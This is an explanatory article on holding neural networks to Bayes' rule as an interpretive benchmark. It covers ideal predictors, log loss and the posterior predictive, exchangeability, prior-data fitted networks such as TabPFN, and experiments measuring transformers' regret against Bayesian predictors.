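# Bayesian Inference as a Benchmark for Explaining Neural Networks

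## What it means to hold a neural network to Bayes' rule

Bayesian inference is a way of reasoning from limited data by assigning probabilities to competing hypotheses and revising them as evidence comes in, using a formula that goes back to the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes. Psychologists began comparing human judgment with this formula in the 1950s, and researchers now do the same for artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI systems. They work out what an ideal reasoner would predict from the information the network receives and compare that with the network's predictions. If the two agree, the problem and its best solution explain much of the network's behaviour. Any disagreement shows which parts of the behaviour need another explanation.

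### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule relates a hypothesis h to some data d:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

The bar means "given". P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing those data if the hypothesis is true. P(h | d) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the data. P(d) is the overall probability of the data, calculated by multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each hypothesis and adding the products. Dividing by P(d) makes the posterior probabilities sum to 1.

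A box holds two kinds of coin in equal numbers. One kind lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. Someone draws a coin without knowing its kind, tosses it three times and gets heads, heads, tails. The prior is 0.5 for each kind. The likelihood is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 for the heads-heavy kind and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 for the other. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.064 and 0.016, and dividing each by their sum, 0.080, gives posteriors of 0.8 and 0.2. The posterior predictive probability that the fourth toss lands heads is the average of the two kinds' chances of heads, weighted by these posteriors, which is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

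Now suppose only one coin in ten is heads-heavy. The same three tosses then give a posterior of about 0.31 for the heads-heavy kind and a forecast of about 0.38. The whole difference comes from the prior. Psychologists who build Bayesian models of the mind treat the prior as a summary of everything other than the data that leads a learner to favour one hypothesis over another, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on these models.

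### Neural networks and in-context learning

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units and the weighted connections between them. Engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network did on an example, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss, so nobody programs the network's behaviour directly. The result can be billions of weights that nobody can read as an explanation of that behaviour. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) observe in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that computer scientists have in this way created systems they do not understand.

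Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn mainly by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training penalty is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The same method works for coin tosses. A forecast of 0.68 for heads has a loss of 0.56 bits (using base-2 logarithms) if the coin lands heads and 1.64 bits if it lands tails. Averaged over many sequences, log loss is lowest for the Bayesian forecast with the correct prior, so training pushes a network towards the benchmark.

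A network's weights stay fixed after training, but the network can still adapt to examples in its input. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, a network trained on thousands of toss sequences, each from a newly drawn coin, can give heads a higher probability after heads, heads, tails than after three tails. The hidden fact behind a sequence, here the kind of coin, is the latent task. The natural standard for such a network is the ideal predictor, a Bayesian predictor that has the correct prior and model of how coins produce tosses but has to infer the latent task from the sequence.

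### Marr's levels and Anderson's rational analysis

The usual account of the kind of explanation an ideal predictor provides comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. Marr (1982) held that completely understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

The computational level concerns what the device does and why. A cash register adds because shoppers expect that buying nothing will cost nothing and that the order in which goods are rung up won't change the total. These expectations and two similar ones are enough to define addition. The algorithmic level concerns how the device does it. A register might store prices as decimal numerals and add from the rightmost column, carrying whenever a column passes 9. The implementation level concerns the mechanical or electronic parts that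 carry out the procedure.

Marr thought the computational level was critically important and regretted how little attention it got. By analogy, he argued that studying feathers alone cannot explain how birds fly, because feathers and wing shapes make sense only once one understands aerodynamics. He also held that the levels constrain one another only loosely, since many algorithms can compute the same sum and many machines can run the same algorithm.

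Ku and colleagues apply the scheme to language models. The analyst can study the training objective and the ideal way to meet it, the representations and procedures that the network has found, or the units and weights. Even a rough argument about the objective can yield a surprising prediction without anyone examining the weights. If a text predictor relies on how common an answer is, much as the coin forecast relies on the mix of coins in the box, it should make more mistakes when the right answer is rare, even on tasks that involve no uncertainty. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, which is much less common in ordinary text.

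The psychologist John Anderson developed a procedure for answering the question at Marr's computational level, which he called rational analysis. In *Is human cognition adaptive?*, Anderson (1991) asked whether one can predict human thinking by assuming that it responds optimally to the demands of the environment. The predictions then come from the statistics of the environment and require few assumptions about the machinery of the mind. *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition* (Chater and Oaksford, 1999) works through the procedure's six steps for the case of forgetting.

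1. Goals: state precisely what the system is for. A memory system should make each item as available as the item is likely to be useful.
2. Environment: build a formal model of the conditions to which the system has adapted. A reader who met a fact about Iraq one sentence ago may well need it in the next sentence. A reader who met it several days ago probably will not.
3. Computational limits: assume as little as possible about them. Anderson assumed that the mind searches memories one after another, at a fixed cost C for each.
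4. Optimal behaviour: derive it from the first three steps. If p is the probability that someone will need an item and G is the gain from retrieving it, the search should stop once pG falls below C.
5. Test: compare the derived behaviour with the evidence. Words in New York Times headlines recur in roughly the pattern that the model assumed, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science in its entry on rational analysis, and the resulting predictions matched qualitative effects in human memory.
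6. Revision: where the predictions fail, change the theory and start again. Large collections of Twitter and Reddit messages later led Anderson and others to alter the memory model.

With people, the first two steps are the weak ones. Psychologists have to guess at a mind's goals and the environment that shaped it, and critics have complained that a theorist can invent an environment to suit the data. These steps are much firmer for neural networks, because engineers wrote the goal down as the loss. In laboratory experiments, the researcher also generates the training data and so knows the environment exactly. Commercial language models fall in between. Their broad objective is public, but the companies that train them often keep the data private, so an analyst has to estimate what the network was trained on.

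### How a Bayesian model can explain a neural network

Bayesian models and neural networks have long been rivals in psychology. Lake (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, describes their strengths as complementary: Bayesian models make it easy to try out different assumptions about what a learner brings to a problem but tend to oversimplify, while neural networks are less prone to oversimplifying but make such assumptions harder to test. Neural networks won out in engineering, where the breakthroughs of the past decade and more came from larger networks and more data, without explicit hypotheses or priors, so one could fairly ask what was left for Bayes' rule to explain.

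Thomas Griffiths, Jian-Qiao Zhu, Erin Grant and Thomas McCoy took up that question in 2024, starting from Marr's three levels of analysis. A Bayesian model describes a problem and its ideal solution, so it belongs at the computational level. Psychologists who use neural networks usually make claims about processes and machinery, which belong at the two levels below. One scientist can describe human memory as an optimal solution, another as a process and a third as a neural circuit, and all of them can be right if the process comes reasonably close to the solution and the circuit carries out something like the process.

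The argument depends on whether networks can approximate Bayesian inference, and Griffiths and colleagues give several reasons to think they can. Reducing log loss is the same as raising the probability the network gives to the data. Some standard training techniques also act like priors. For instance, shrinking the weights slightly after each step is consistent with a Gaussian prior that favours small weights.

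Bayesian models whose hypotheses are grammars or computer programs are an awkward case, because a network contains only continuous numbers. Griffiths and colleagues reply that the grammars specify which conclusions a learner favours, and that a network could favour the same conclusions without containing a grammar. McCoy and Griffiths had already tested this in 2023. They drew many formal languages, meaning sets of strings that follow a rule, from a Bayesian model's grammar-based prior, and set a network's starting weights so that it could quickly adapt to any of them. The network then learned new formal languages from the same amount of data as a Bayesian model with explicit grammars.

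An engineer who uses deep learning has chosen one way of solving a problem, but the problem still has an ideal solution, which an analyst can derive without examining the network's internals. This is most useful when a company releases neither the weights nor the training data. Griffiths and colleagues caution that a network may not agree with Bayesian inference under any prior. In that case the ideal solution is only a starting point, though systematic deviations from it may reveal approximate inference with limited resources. Researchers disagree about how much a close match would prove.

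### What "normative" means

Researchers call the Bayesian solution normative, meaning that it is the best prediction available under stated assumptions. These assumptions are a set of hypotheses, their prior and likelihood, and a measure of error. If an assumption changes, the best prediction can change too. For the fourth toss, 0.68 and 0.38 are both normative forecasts, but for different boxes of coins. When a network forecasts 0.38 and the analyst expected 0.68, the network may be predicting badly, or its training may have included a different mix of coins than the analyst assumed.

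The word also implies nothing about the calculations inside the network. In the coin example, the posterior depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails, because each head multiplies the odds of the heads-heavy kind by 4 and each tail divides them by 4. A mechanism that tracks this difference and applies the right fixed function to it will produce exactly the ideal forecasts, without storing any hypotheses or multiplying a prior by a likelihood. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) explains the success of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in a similar way. Attention, which gathers information from earlier tokens, can accumulate the necessary counts, and another part of the network learns the map from counts to forecast.

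Some researchers use Bayesian models without claiming optimality. In *Bayesian Models of Cognition Revisited* (UC Irvine, 2016), Tauber distinguishes the common practice of using the model as a standard of optimal behaviour from a descriptive approach that uses it only to express a psychological theory precisely.

Holding a neural network to Bayes' rule is different from building a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. Bayesian neural networks go back to work by David MacKay and Radford Neal in the 1990s. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) describes the method in three steps: choose a prior over the weights, compute the posterior over the weights given the training data, and average the network's predictions over that posterior. The purpose is to give the network a usable measure of its own uncertainty.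 When an ordinary network is held to Bayes' rule, its weights stay fixed. The hypotheses are then latent tasks, such as the kind of coin, and the data are the tokens in the input.

### Three uses of the benchmark

The first use is to interpret trained networks, usually small ones in settings where a researcher can calculate the ideal predictor. Feder and Urbanke trained one transformer on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and a second on coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. They then tested both on the same sequences from 20% and 80% coins. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer lost 2.293 bits less than the second. The gap between the two corresponding Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits, so the narrower prior helped the network as much as it helped the ideal predictor, within the margin of error. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025)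 explicitly use rational analysis in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* to study why some transformers behave as if their prior covered only the tasks in their training data, and others as if it covered the whole distribution those tasks came from.

Other researchers want to know how well a system reasons from evidence, regardless of its training. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave language models a prior and a series of experimental results, asked for updated probabilities and measured their distance from the correct posterior. The models generally violated Bayes' rule unless they could reason at length. When they could also run code, they came close even to posteriors that have no exact formula. The tasks used invented proteins that no training text describes, so a poor score shows that a model failed at the task but gives little evidence about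 which predictor its training favoured.

The remaining use is to work backwards from a network's answers to a prior that would account for them, as psychologists do with people. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, showed small language models random strings of letters and asked how many places along the alphabet someone had shifted the original text to produce them. A random string gives no evidence for one shift over another, so a model without preferences would spread its probability evenly over the 26 possible shifts. Each model instead favoured some shifts over others, in its own pattern. Cheng and colleagues use the same method to study social stereotypes in language models. They say they do not assume the models carry out Bayesian inference, and offer the inferred prior as a summary of a model's systematic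 preferences.

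## Stating the problem and deriving the ideal predictor

Before comparing a network with the ideal predictor, an analyst has to derive the ideal predictor's forecasts. The analyst specifies the latent task, the likelihood and the prior, then calculates the posterior predictive distribution from them.

### Writing the problem down

Suppose a program generates coin tosses to train a network. For each sequence, it picks the latent task, a bias θ that is the coin's chance of heads, and then tosses that coin repeatedly. The tosses are independent given θ, so a particular sequence with h heads and t tails has likelihood θ^h × (1 − θ)^t. We now need only the prior, which is the distribution the program draws θ from.

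After training, the network receives ten tosses, six of them heads. If the program picks θ uniformly between 0 and 1, the posterior is proportional to θ^6 × (1 − θ)^4, and the forecast for the next toss is the posterior average of θ:

P(heads) = ∫θ^7(1 − θ)^4 dθ / ∫θ^6(1 − θ)^4 dθ = (7! 4! / 12!) / (6! 4! / 11!) = 7/12 ≈ 0.583

The integrals run from 0 to 1 and use the standard result ∫θ^a(1 − θ)^b dθ = a! b! / (a + b + 1)!. The same steps give a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) that the next toss is heads after h heads in n tosses.

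Now suppose the program uses only biases of 0.2 and 0.8, equally often. Each head multiplies the odds of the 0.8 coin by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, so six heads and four tails give odds of 16 to 1. The forecast is 0.8 × 16/17 + 0.2 × 1/17 = 13/17 ≈ 0.765, well above the observed 60% of heads because this program has no coin with a bias near 0.6.

Each forecast is correct for its own program, and the ten tosses are weak evidence of which program produced them. Their exact sequence has probability 1/2,310 under the uniform prior and about 1/4,490 under the two-coin prior, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. The benchmark requires choosing a prior, and forecasting the raw frequency of 0.6 doesn't avoid that choice. After a single head, that rule would give tails a probability of zero, which makes sense only if every coin has two heads or two tails.

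Much of the research on small networks uses problems whose ideal forecast has a formula. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) brings together three such problems. The coin problem with a uniform prior is the two-colour case of the urn problem.

| Problem | Latent task | Likelihood | Prior | Ideal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | The mix of K colours in an urn | Independent draws from that mix | All mixes equally likely | (times this colour has come up + 1) / (draws so far + K) |
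| Markov chain | A table of the chances of moving between K states | The next state depends only on the present one | All possible rows of the table equally likely | (times this move has followed the present state + 1) / (moves so far out of the present state + K) |
| Linear regression | A set of weights | The output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise | Each weight normally distributed around 0 | A bell curve centred on the ridge-regression prediction (a least-squares fit that penalises large weights) |

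Most other problems have no such formula. Feder and Urbanke evaluated their benchmark numerically for sources more complicated than coins. In one of these, every sequence used a new hidden code for its symbols, and the ideal predictor had to average over all possible codes.

### Why log loss leads to the posterior predictive

Let x be the history so far, y the next token and q(y | x) the probability the network gives to y. The expected log loss, over a random task, history and next token, is

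L(q) = Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x,y P(x, y | θ) × [−log q(y | x)]

1. Sum over the tasks. The network receives x but never θ, so q is the same for every θ. The sum Σ_θ P(θ) P(x, y | θ) is simply P(x, y), and L(q) = −Σ_x,y P(x, y) log q(y | x).
2. Separate the history from the next token. Write P(x, y) = P(x) × p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that y follows x for someone who doesn't know the task. Then L(q) = Σ_x P(x) × [−Σ_y p(y | x) log q(y | x)].
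3. Split the bracket by writing −log q as −log p + log(p/q). This gives L(q) = Σ_x P(x) × [H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)]. H(p) = −Σ_y p log p is the entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the next token. KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p log(p/q) is the KL divergence of the network's forecast from p.
4. Show that the KL divergence is never negative. For any positive z, ln z ≤ z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. Setting z = q/p gives −KL = Σ_y p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ_y (q − p) ≤ 0. The divergence is therefore zero only when q equals p for every possible next token.
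5. Identify p. By Bayes' rule, p(y | x) = Σ_θ P(θ | x) P(y | θ, x), which is the posterior predictive.

The entropy doesn't depend on the network, so training can reduce only the KL term. For every history that training can produce, that term is zero exactly when the forecast is the posterior predictive. In the two-coin case, after six heads in ten tosses, the entropy is 0.787 bits. A network that gave heads a probability of 7/12 would have an expected loss of 0.892 bits, and the extra 0.105 bits is the KL divergence.

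This proof for sequences comes from *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), a report by Ortega, Wang and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. They also explain why the network needs no formula for the posterior. If we collect every training sequence in the two-coin program that begins with the same ten tosses, six of them heads, then 16 out of 17 come from 0.8 coins, and 13 out of 17 continue with heads. A network that matches that frequency of heads has matched the posterior predictive. Ortega and colleagues call such training data Bayes-filtered.

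Even the ideal predictor does worse than a forecaster who knows the coin, but its total extra loss is at most −log₂ P(θ), where P(θ) is the prior probability of the true coin. This is because the probability it assigns to a whole sequence is an average over the coins, weighted by the prior, so it is at least P(θ) times the sequence's probability under the true coin. For two equally common coins, the extra loss is at most 1 bit, however long the sequence.

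### When the conditions fail

Aswadi and colleagues write that a trained transformer would equal the posterior predictive given enough capacity, infinite data and perfect optimization, but that these conditions don't hold in practice.

A network has enough capacity if some setting of its weights produces the ideal forecasts. For coins, it must at least be able to track the counts. If no setting does, the loss is lowest for the forecasts the network can produce that have the smallest average KL divergence from the ideal ones. The average weights each history by P(x), so a network that is too small minimizes the loss by being accurate on common histories and making its errors on rare ones.

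Limited data can change the prior. If the training sequences come from only 50 coins, a memorizing predictor whose prior covers just those 50 has the lowest loss, although some networks behave more like a generalizing predictor whose prior covers the full range of biases. Imperfect optimization leaves the network's loss above the minimum, and researchers can measure this gap in bits.

Even perfect training would leave some forecasts undetermined, because a history that never occurs in training has P(x) = 0 and drops out of the loss. If every training sequence has ten tosses, the loss does not constrain the forecast for the twentieth. Ortega and colleagues note that accuracy on longer sequences depends on how well the network generalizes. For histories that do occur, minimizing the loss determines the forecasts but not how the network computes them, so training runs that start from different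 random weights can produce the same forecasts through different internal computations.

### When a predictor counts as Bayesian

An analyst with a trained network often has the opposite problem of determining whether any prior could have produced the network's forecasts. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti answered this question for exchangeable data, in which reordering a sequence leaves its probability unchanged. Tosses of a coin with unknown bias are exchangeable but not independent, because each toss gives information about the coin. Under the uniform prior, heads has probability 1/2 on the first toss and 2/3 on the second if the first landed heads.

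Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that exchangeability describes what an observer knows and need not describe how the data were generated. For example, an urn's contents may be fixed, not chosen at random, but an observer who judges the order of the draws to be uninformative will still forecast as if the contents had been sampled from a prior.

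De Finetti's theorem makes this exact. If an infinite sequence of tosses is exchangeable, there is exactly one prior π over biases such that every sequence of h heads and t tails has probability

P(sequence) = ∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^t dπ(θ)

De Finetti proved this two-outcome case in 1929, according to *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020), and the theorem now covers much more general data. The sequence must be infinite, or at least extendable without limit. Two draws without replacement from an urn holding one white and one black ball are exchangeable, since either order has probability 1/2, but no mixture of coins always gives two different results in two flips.

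Multiplying a network's forecasts for successive tosses gives a probability for every sequence. If these probabilities never depend on the order of the outcomes, the network behaves exactly like a Bayesian predictor with some prior, even if nobody wrote that prior down. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) calls such a transformer "in-context exchangeable" and points out that de Finetti's theorem applies only to transformers of this kind.

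Fortini and Petrone give two conditions that together are necessary and sufficient for a predictor's forecasts to come from some prior over biases. The forecast must not depend on the order of past observations, and the next two outcomes must have the same joint probability in either order. Consider a predictor that gives heads probability 0.5 on the first toss, 0.8 after one head and 0.4 after one tail. It gives heads-then-tails a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and tails-then-heads 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so no prior over biases can produce its forecasts. The two-coin predictor gives 0.16 to both orders.

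Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, apply the theorem to language models that learn from independent examples in a prompt. They conclude that such a model's predictions are exchangeable if and only if it corresponds to a Bayesian model that treats the examples as independent. They found that GPT-4 and other models of the time violated the martingale property, which follows from exchangeability.

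A predictor can meet these conditions without being ideal. For example, a network that always forecasts (h + 1)/(n + 2) is Bayesian with a uniform prior, but it predicts the 0.2 and 0.8 coins worse than the ideal predictor does.

Order matters in many kinds of data. For Markov chains, a theorem by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman replaces exchangeability with the weaker condition that two sequences with the same first state and the same number of each kind of transition must have the same probability. If the chain also keeps returning to every state, the predictor is again Bayesian, with a prior over tables of transition probabilities. Text has no comparably simple symmetry. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) acknowledges that language isn't exchangeable and suggests that at most some aspects of it are partly exchangeable, such as sentences that contribute independently to a paragraph's meaning.

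Without some such symmetry, almost any predictor can be called Bayesian. Any set of next-token forecasts defines a probability for every text, and we can always describe those probabilities as a Bayesian model with a single hypothesis. For text, an analyst has to argue for a particular latent structure.

### Networks trained on samples from a prior

Ortega and colleagues wrote about meta-learning, in which engineers train a network on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Their training loop draws a task from the prior, generates a sequence, sums the log loss of the network's predictions, adjusts the weights and repeats.

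They tried it on coins with a uniform prior, using a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from each step to the next. They trained the network on 1,000 batches of 100 ten-toss sequences. In theory the memory needs one state for each pair of head and tail counts, so heads-tails and tails-heads should lead to the same state. Plotted in two dimensions, the trained network's memory states formed almost the same grid, though they compared the two only by eye and for one small network. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) later studied this systematically and reported that trained recurrent networks behaved almost indistinguishably from Bayes-optimal agents.

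*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) turned the result into a statistical tool, the prior-data fitted network. Statisticians can often simulate data from a prior when they can't calculate the posterior predictive, and the network learns the posterior predictive from the simulations. The training program draws a small dataset from the prior, hides some of its labels, and trains a transformer to predict them from the remaining rows.

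They first tested the method on Gaussian processes, priors over smooth curves with a known exact answer, and the network's predictions and confidence intervals nearly matched it. They then made the smoothness and scale of the curves unknown too, so no exact answer was available. Methods can still be ranked, because the proof above shows that log loss equals KL divergence plus a constant, so the method with the lower loss is closer to the true posterior predictive. The transformer had a lower loss than two standard approximations, and it was more than 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other.

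Müller and colleagues gave the transformer no information about the position of each row, so its forecasts cannot depend on the order of the data. This guarantees the first of Fortini and Petrone's conditions, but whether the second holds still depends on training.

TabPFN, the practical descendant of this work, predicts missing values in tables such as medical records or materials data. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained it on about 100 million artificial tables. To make each table, they generated a random causal diagram, passed noise through it using small neural networks, decision trees and other functions, and picked points in the diagram to serve as columns. The trained network takes a real table as input and predicts without changing its weights. On classification tables of up to 10,000 rows, it did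 better in 2.8 seconds than an ensemble of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. The latest version, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), handles a million rows and ranked first on seven benchmarks.

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior predictive for a prior this complicated, so the case for calling TabPFN Bayesian depends on the proof and the simpler checks. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report on a similar system, notes that such a network works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles those drawn from the prior.

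There is evidence that the artificial tables don't fully represent real data. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) continued training an earlier version of TabPFN on real tables, which improved its predictions on 29 small datasets. TabPFN-3.5 improved partly because its artificial tables were adjusted to include harder kinds of data. Tuned conventional neural networks still did better than TabPFN-3.5 on one benchmark's largest tables, and on tables where the rows to be predicted come from a later period or a new group, such as another hospital. When the benchmark left out tables of more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched these networks on later periods and new groups.

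### In-context learning as inference of a hidden concept

A language model trains on whatever text its makers collect, so nobody chooses its prior. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) asked whether the same reasoning could explain why such a model learns from examples in its prompt. One of their prompts lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave "Polish" the highest probability.

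In this account, each training document has a latent concept, such as the usual form of a short biography: name, nationality, occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. It can also infer the concept from a prompt with several examples, although such a prompt is an unlikely document, since biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name.

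Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can still work despite this mismatch. Every example adds evidence for the right concept over each rival concept, just as a toss shifts the odds between the 0.2 and 0.8 coins. The unnatural jump between examples can add misleading evidence, but only up to a fixed amount. If the real evidence per example exceeds that amount for every rival, the odds of every rival shrink towards zero as examples accumulate, and the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one. Longer examples help because they carry more evidence. The theorem covers only the most probable answer in the limit of many examples, and doesn't guarantee anything about the probabilities after three or four.

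It assumes a good deal about the training data and the model:

- The model reproduces the distribution of its training text exactly.
- Each document has one concept, which fixes a hidden Markov model, a chain of hidden states that each emit a token.
- The concept behind the prompt is among those in training.
- A separator, such as a line break, stands between examples and is not much more likely under one concept than another.
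- Examples begin roughly as text normally does after a separator.
- Under the right concept, any hidden state can follow any other, and every token can occur.

Real text meets these conditions loosely at best. Recipes, biographies and court judgments have recognizable forms that run through a whole document. But documents change subject, line breaks are far more common in poetry or computer code than in essays, and grammar rules out many transitions. Xie and colleagues describe real training data as messy, and tested the theory on 1,000 artificial documents, totaling about 10 million tokens and built from five concepts.

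Small transformers trained on this text learned from examples, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. They lost this ability when the training text had only one concept. The theory did not cover some other results. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. A 16-layer transformer answered 85% of prompts correctly and a 12-layer one 81%, though both had the same loss on ordinary text, possibly because prompts are such unlikely documents that errors on them hardly affect the average loss.

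The transformers also failed on prompts from five concepts that were missing from the training text, as one would expect if they were choosing among the concepts they were trained on. The researchers could run this test because they had generated every document themselves. They note that it is hard to tell whether a large language model's training data included a given task.

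## Measuring how far a trained network is from the ideal

When a researcher has written the program that generates a network's training data, the comparison with the ideal predictor can be a controlled experiment. The researcher trains the network on sequences from the program, fixes its weights and generates new sequences for testing. The network and the ideal predictor each forecast every next token in the same test sequences. A run of unlikely tokens therefore raises both losses, and the effect largely cancels out when the losses are compared.

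### Regret and the gap to the ideal

Part of any log loss comes from randomness that no predictor could remove, so the loss alone is hard to interpret. Researchers therefore compare each predictor with one that has the latent task, such as the coin's bias. The expected extra loss is the predictor's regret. After t tokens, the regret of a predictor M is

r_M(t) = E[KL(P_θ ‖ Q_M)]

Here P_θ is the true distribution of the next token, Q_M is M's forecast, and E is the average over latent tasks and the histories they generate. The gap to the ideal is the network's regret minus the ideal predictor's regret, which equals the difference between their log losses.

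In the earlier two-coin example, after six heads in ten tosses, the ideal forecast had an expected loss of 0.787 bits and a forecast of 7/12 had an expected loss of 0.892 bits. A forecaster who knew the coin would have an expected loss of 0.722 bits, so the regrets are 0.065 and 0.170 bits. They differ by 0.105 bits, which is the KL divergence that appeared in the log-loss derivation.

The gap equals the KL divergence only on average over the training prior. The six heads came from the 0.2 coin with probability 1/17, in which case 7/12 is the better forecast by 0.58 bits. A test that uses only one coin can therefore produce a negative gap, even though no predictor can beat the ideal on average over the whole mix of coins.

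### Six sources with known answers

Feder and Urbanke applied this method to six kinds of source. All except the coins are Markov chains. The six kinds differ in what their sequences have in common.

In two of them, each token stands for a pair of values, and each value follows its own independent chain. The code that links pairs to tokens is either the same in every sequence or hidden and redrawn for each one. In the "uniform base" source, the rows of the transition table are drawn separately and share only a depth, which controls how strongly each row favours a few tokens. In the "shared base" source, every row is a reshaped version of one hidden list of token frequencies, so tokens seen in one context help with predictions in all the others. The last source mixes three of these families.

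The table gives the largest gap at any tested length, in bits per token. Where there were two training runs, it gives the result from the worse one.

| Source | What each new sequence hides | Two layers | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | The bias | About 0.002 in total over 256 tosses | Not tested |
| Pairs, fixed code | Two small transition tables | 0.124 | 0.049 (four layers) |
| Pairs, hidden code | Two small tables and the code | 0.13 | 0.025 (eight layers) |
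| Uniform base | One large table | 0.087 | 0.041 (four layers) |
| Shared base | One large table and its frequency list | 0.220 | 0.007 (eight layers) |
| Mixture (first four tokens) | The family and its tables | 0.020 | 0.008 (four layers) |

The two-layer networks have about half a million weights (0.1 million for coins), the four-layer ones 3.5 million, and the eight-layer ones 26 million. The eight-layer networks also trained on 25.6 million sequences, four times as many as most of the others, so their advantage comes from both size and training.

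The most revealing case is the hidden code, where the ideal predictor averages over 259,459,200 distinct codes for 16 tokens. Feder and Urbanke also scored a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs and treats the 16 tokens as one ordinary Markov chain. After 1,024 tokens, the ideal predictor had a regret of 0.038 bits and the simpler one 0.124. Two-layer networks scored 0.143 and 0.134 in two runs, no better than the simpler predictor. If the networks had been compared only with the ideal predictor, they might have seemed to roughly approximate it.

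Four times as much training lowered the two-layer scores only to 0.128 and 0.120. Four-layer networks with the same extra training reached 0.107 in one run and 0.056 in the other. The runs differed in their random starting weights and training sequences, so a single run could have been misleading about what four layers can do. Both eight-layer networks reached 0.040, close to the ideal.

The score at the end of a sequence also does not show earlier errors. With eight layers, the gap was only 0.002 bits after 1,024 tokens but 0.022 to 0.025 bits after 256. Feder and Urbanke suggest that the ideal forecast is hardest to imitate at intermediate lengths. The posterior over codes is nearly flat early in the sequence, and one code dominates late in the sequence, but in between the forecast depends on a delicate weighting of many codes.

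Part of the total loss over a sequence is unavoidable. Over 1,024 predictions, the ideal predictor loses 27.5 bits more than a predictor that has the code, just under the theoretical maximum of log₂ 259,459,200, or about 28 bits. The two-layer networks with the standard amount of training lost 105 to 108 bits more than the ideal predictor, and the eight-layer ones lost 8 to 10 bits more.

### Scoring rival predictors

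A network may match the ideal predictor's average loss because the test was too easy to distinguish the ideal predictor from simpler ones. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) compares transformers with several candidate predictors at once. Each transformer predicted a function's output for a new input from example input-output pairs. Training used squared error instead of log loss, so the ideal prediction was the posterior mean.

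In one experiment, the functions were weighted sums of ten inputs. The weights came from one of two clusters, with the first weight centred on +3 in one and −3 in the other. The ideal predictor computes the best answer for each cluster and averages the two according to the clusters' posterior probabilities. Panwar and colleagues compared the transformer with this mixture predictor and the two single-cluster predictors, and found that its error almost exactly followed the mixture's. The mixture predictor and the correct single-cluster predictor differ only on prompts with fewer than ten examples, because ten examples determine all ten weights and both predictors then have zero error.

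Two predictors can have equal errors but make different predictions, since one may guess too high and the other too low. Panwar and colleagues therefore kept the examples fixed, recorded the network's outputs at 20 new inputs, and solved for the weights implied by these outputs. The weights were almost identical to the mixture predictor's at every prompt length.

Panwar and colleagues also tested whether transformers have a built-in preference for simple functions. They trained networks on functions made of waves of up to ten frequencies. When all ten were equally common in training, the networks showed no preference. When low frequencies were more common, the networks favoured them after about two examples, and training with more high frequencies produced the opposite preference. The prior in the training data therefore explains the apparent preference for simple functions. For some other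 function families, the ideal predictor is impractical to compute, so the researchers compared the networks with sampling methods or strong standard algorithms instead. A match with these substitutes is weaker evidence that a network is close to the ideal, because the substitutes may fall short of it themselves.

A predictor with extra information is a useful second reference. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) compares transformers trained on a mixture of function families with the ideal predictor for the mixture and with an oracle that is given the true family. The transformers stayed close to the mixture predictor and approached the oracle as examples accumulated. If the oracle had been the only reference, they would have seemed to do poorly on short prompts just because they had to infer the family. In Feder and Urbanke's experiments with a mixture of three families,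 even the ideal mixture predictor loses 0.176 bits more over the first four predictions than a predictor that is given the family. Their two-layer networks lost 0.209 and 0.212 bits more, so most of this early extra loss came from unavoidable uncertainty about the family.

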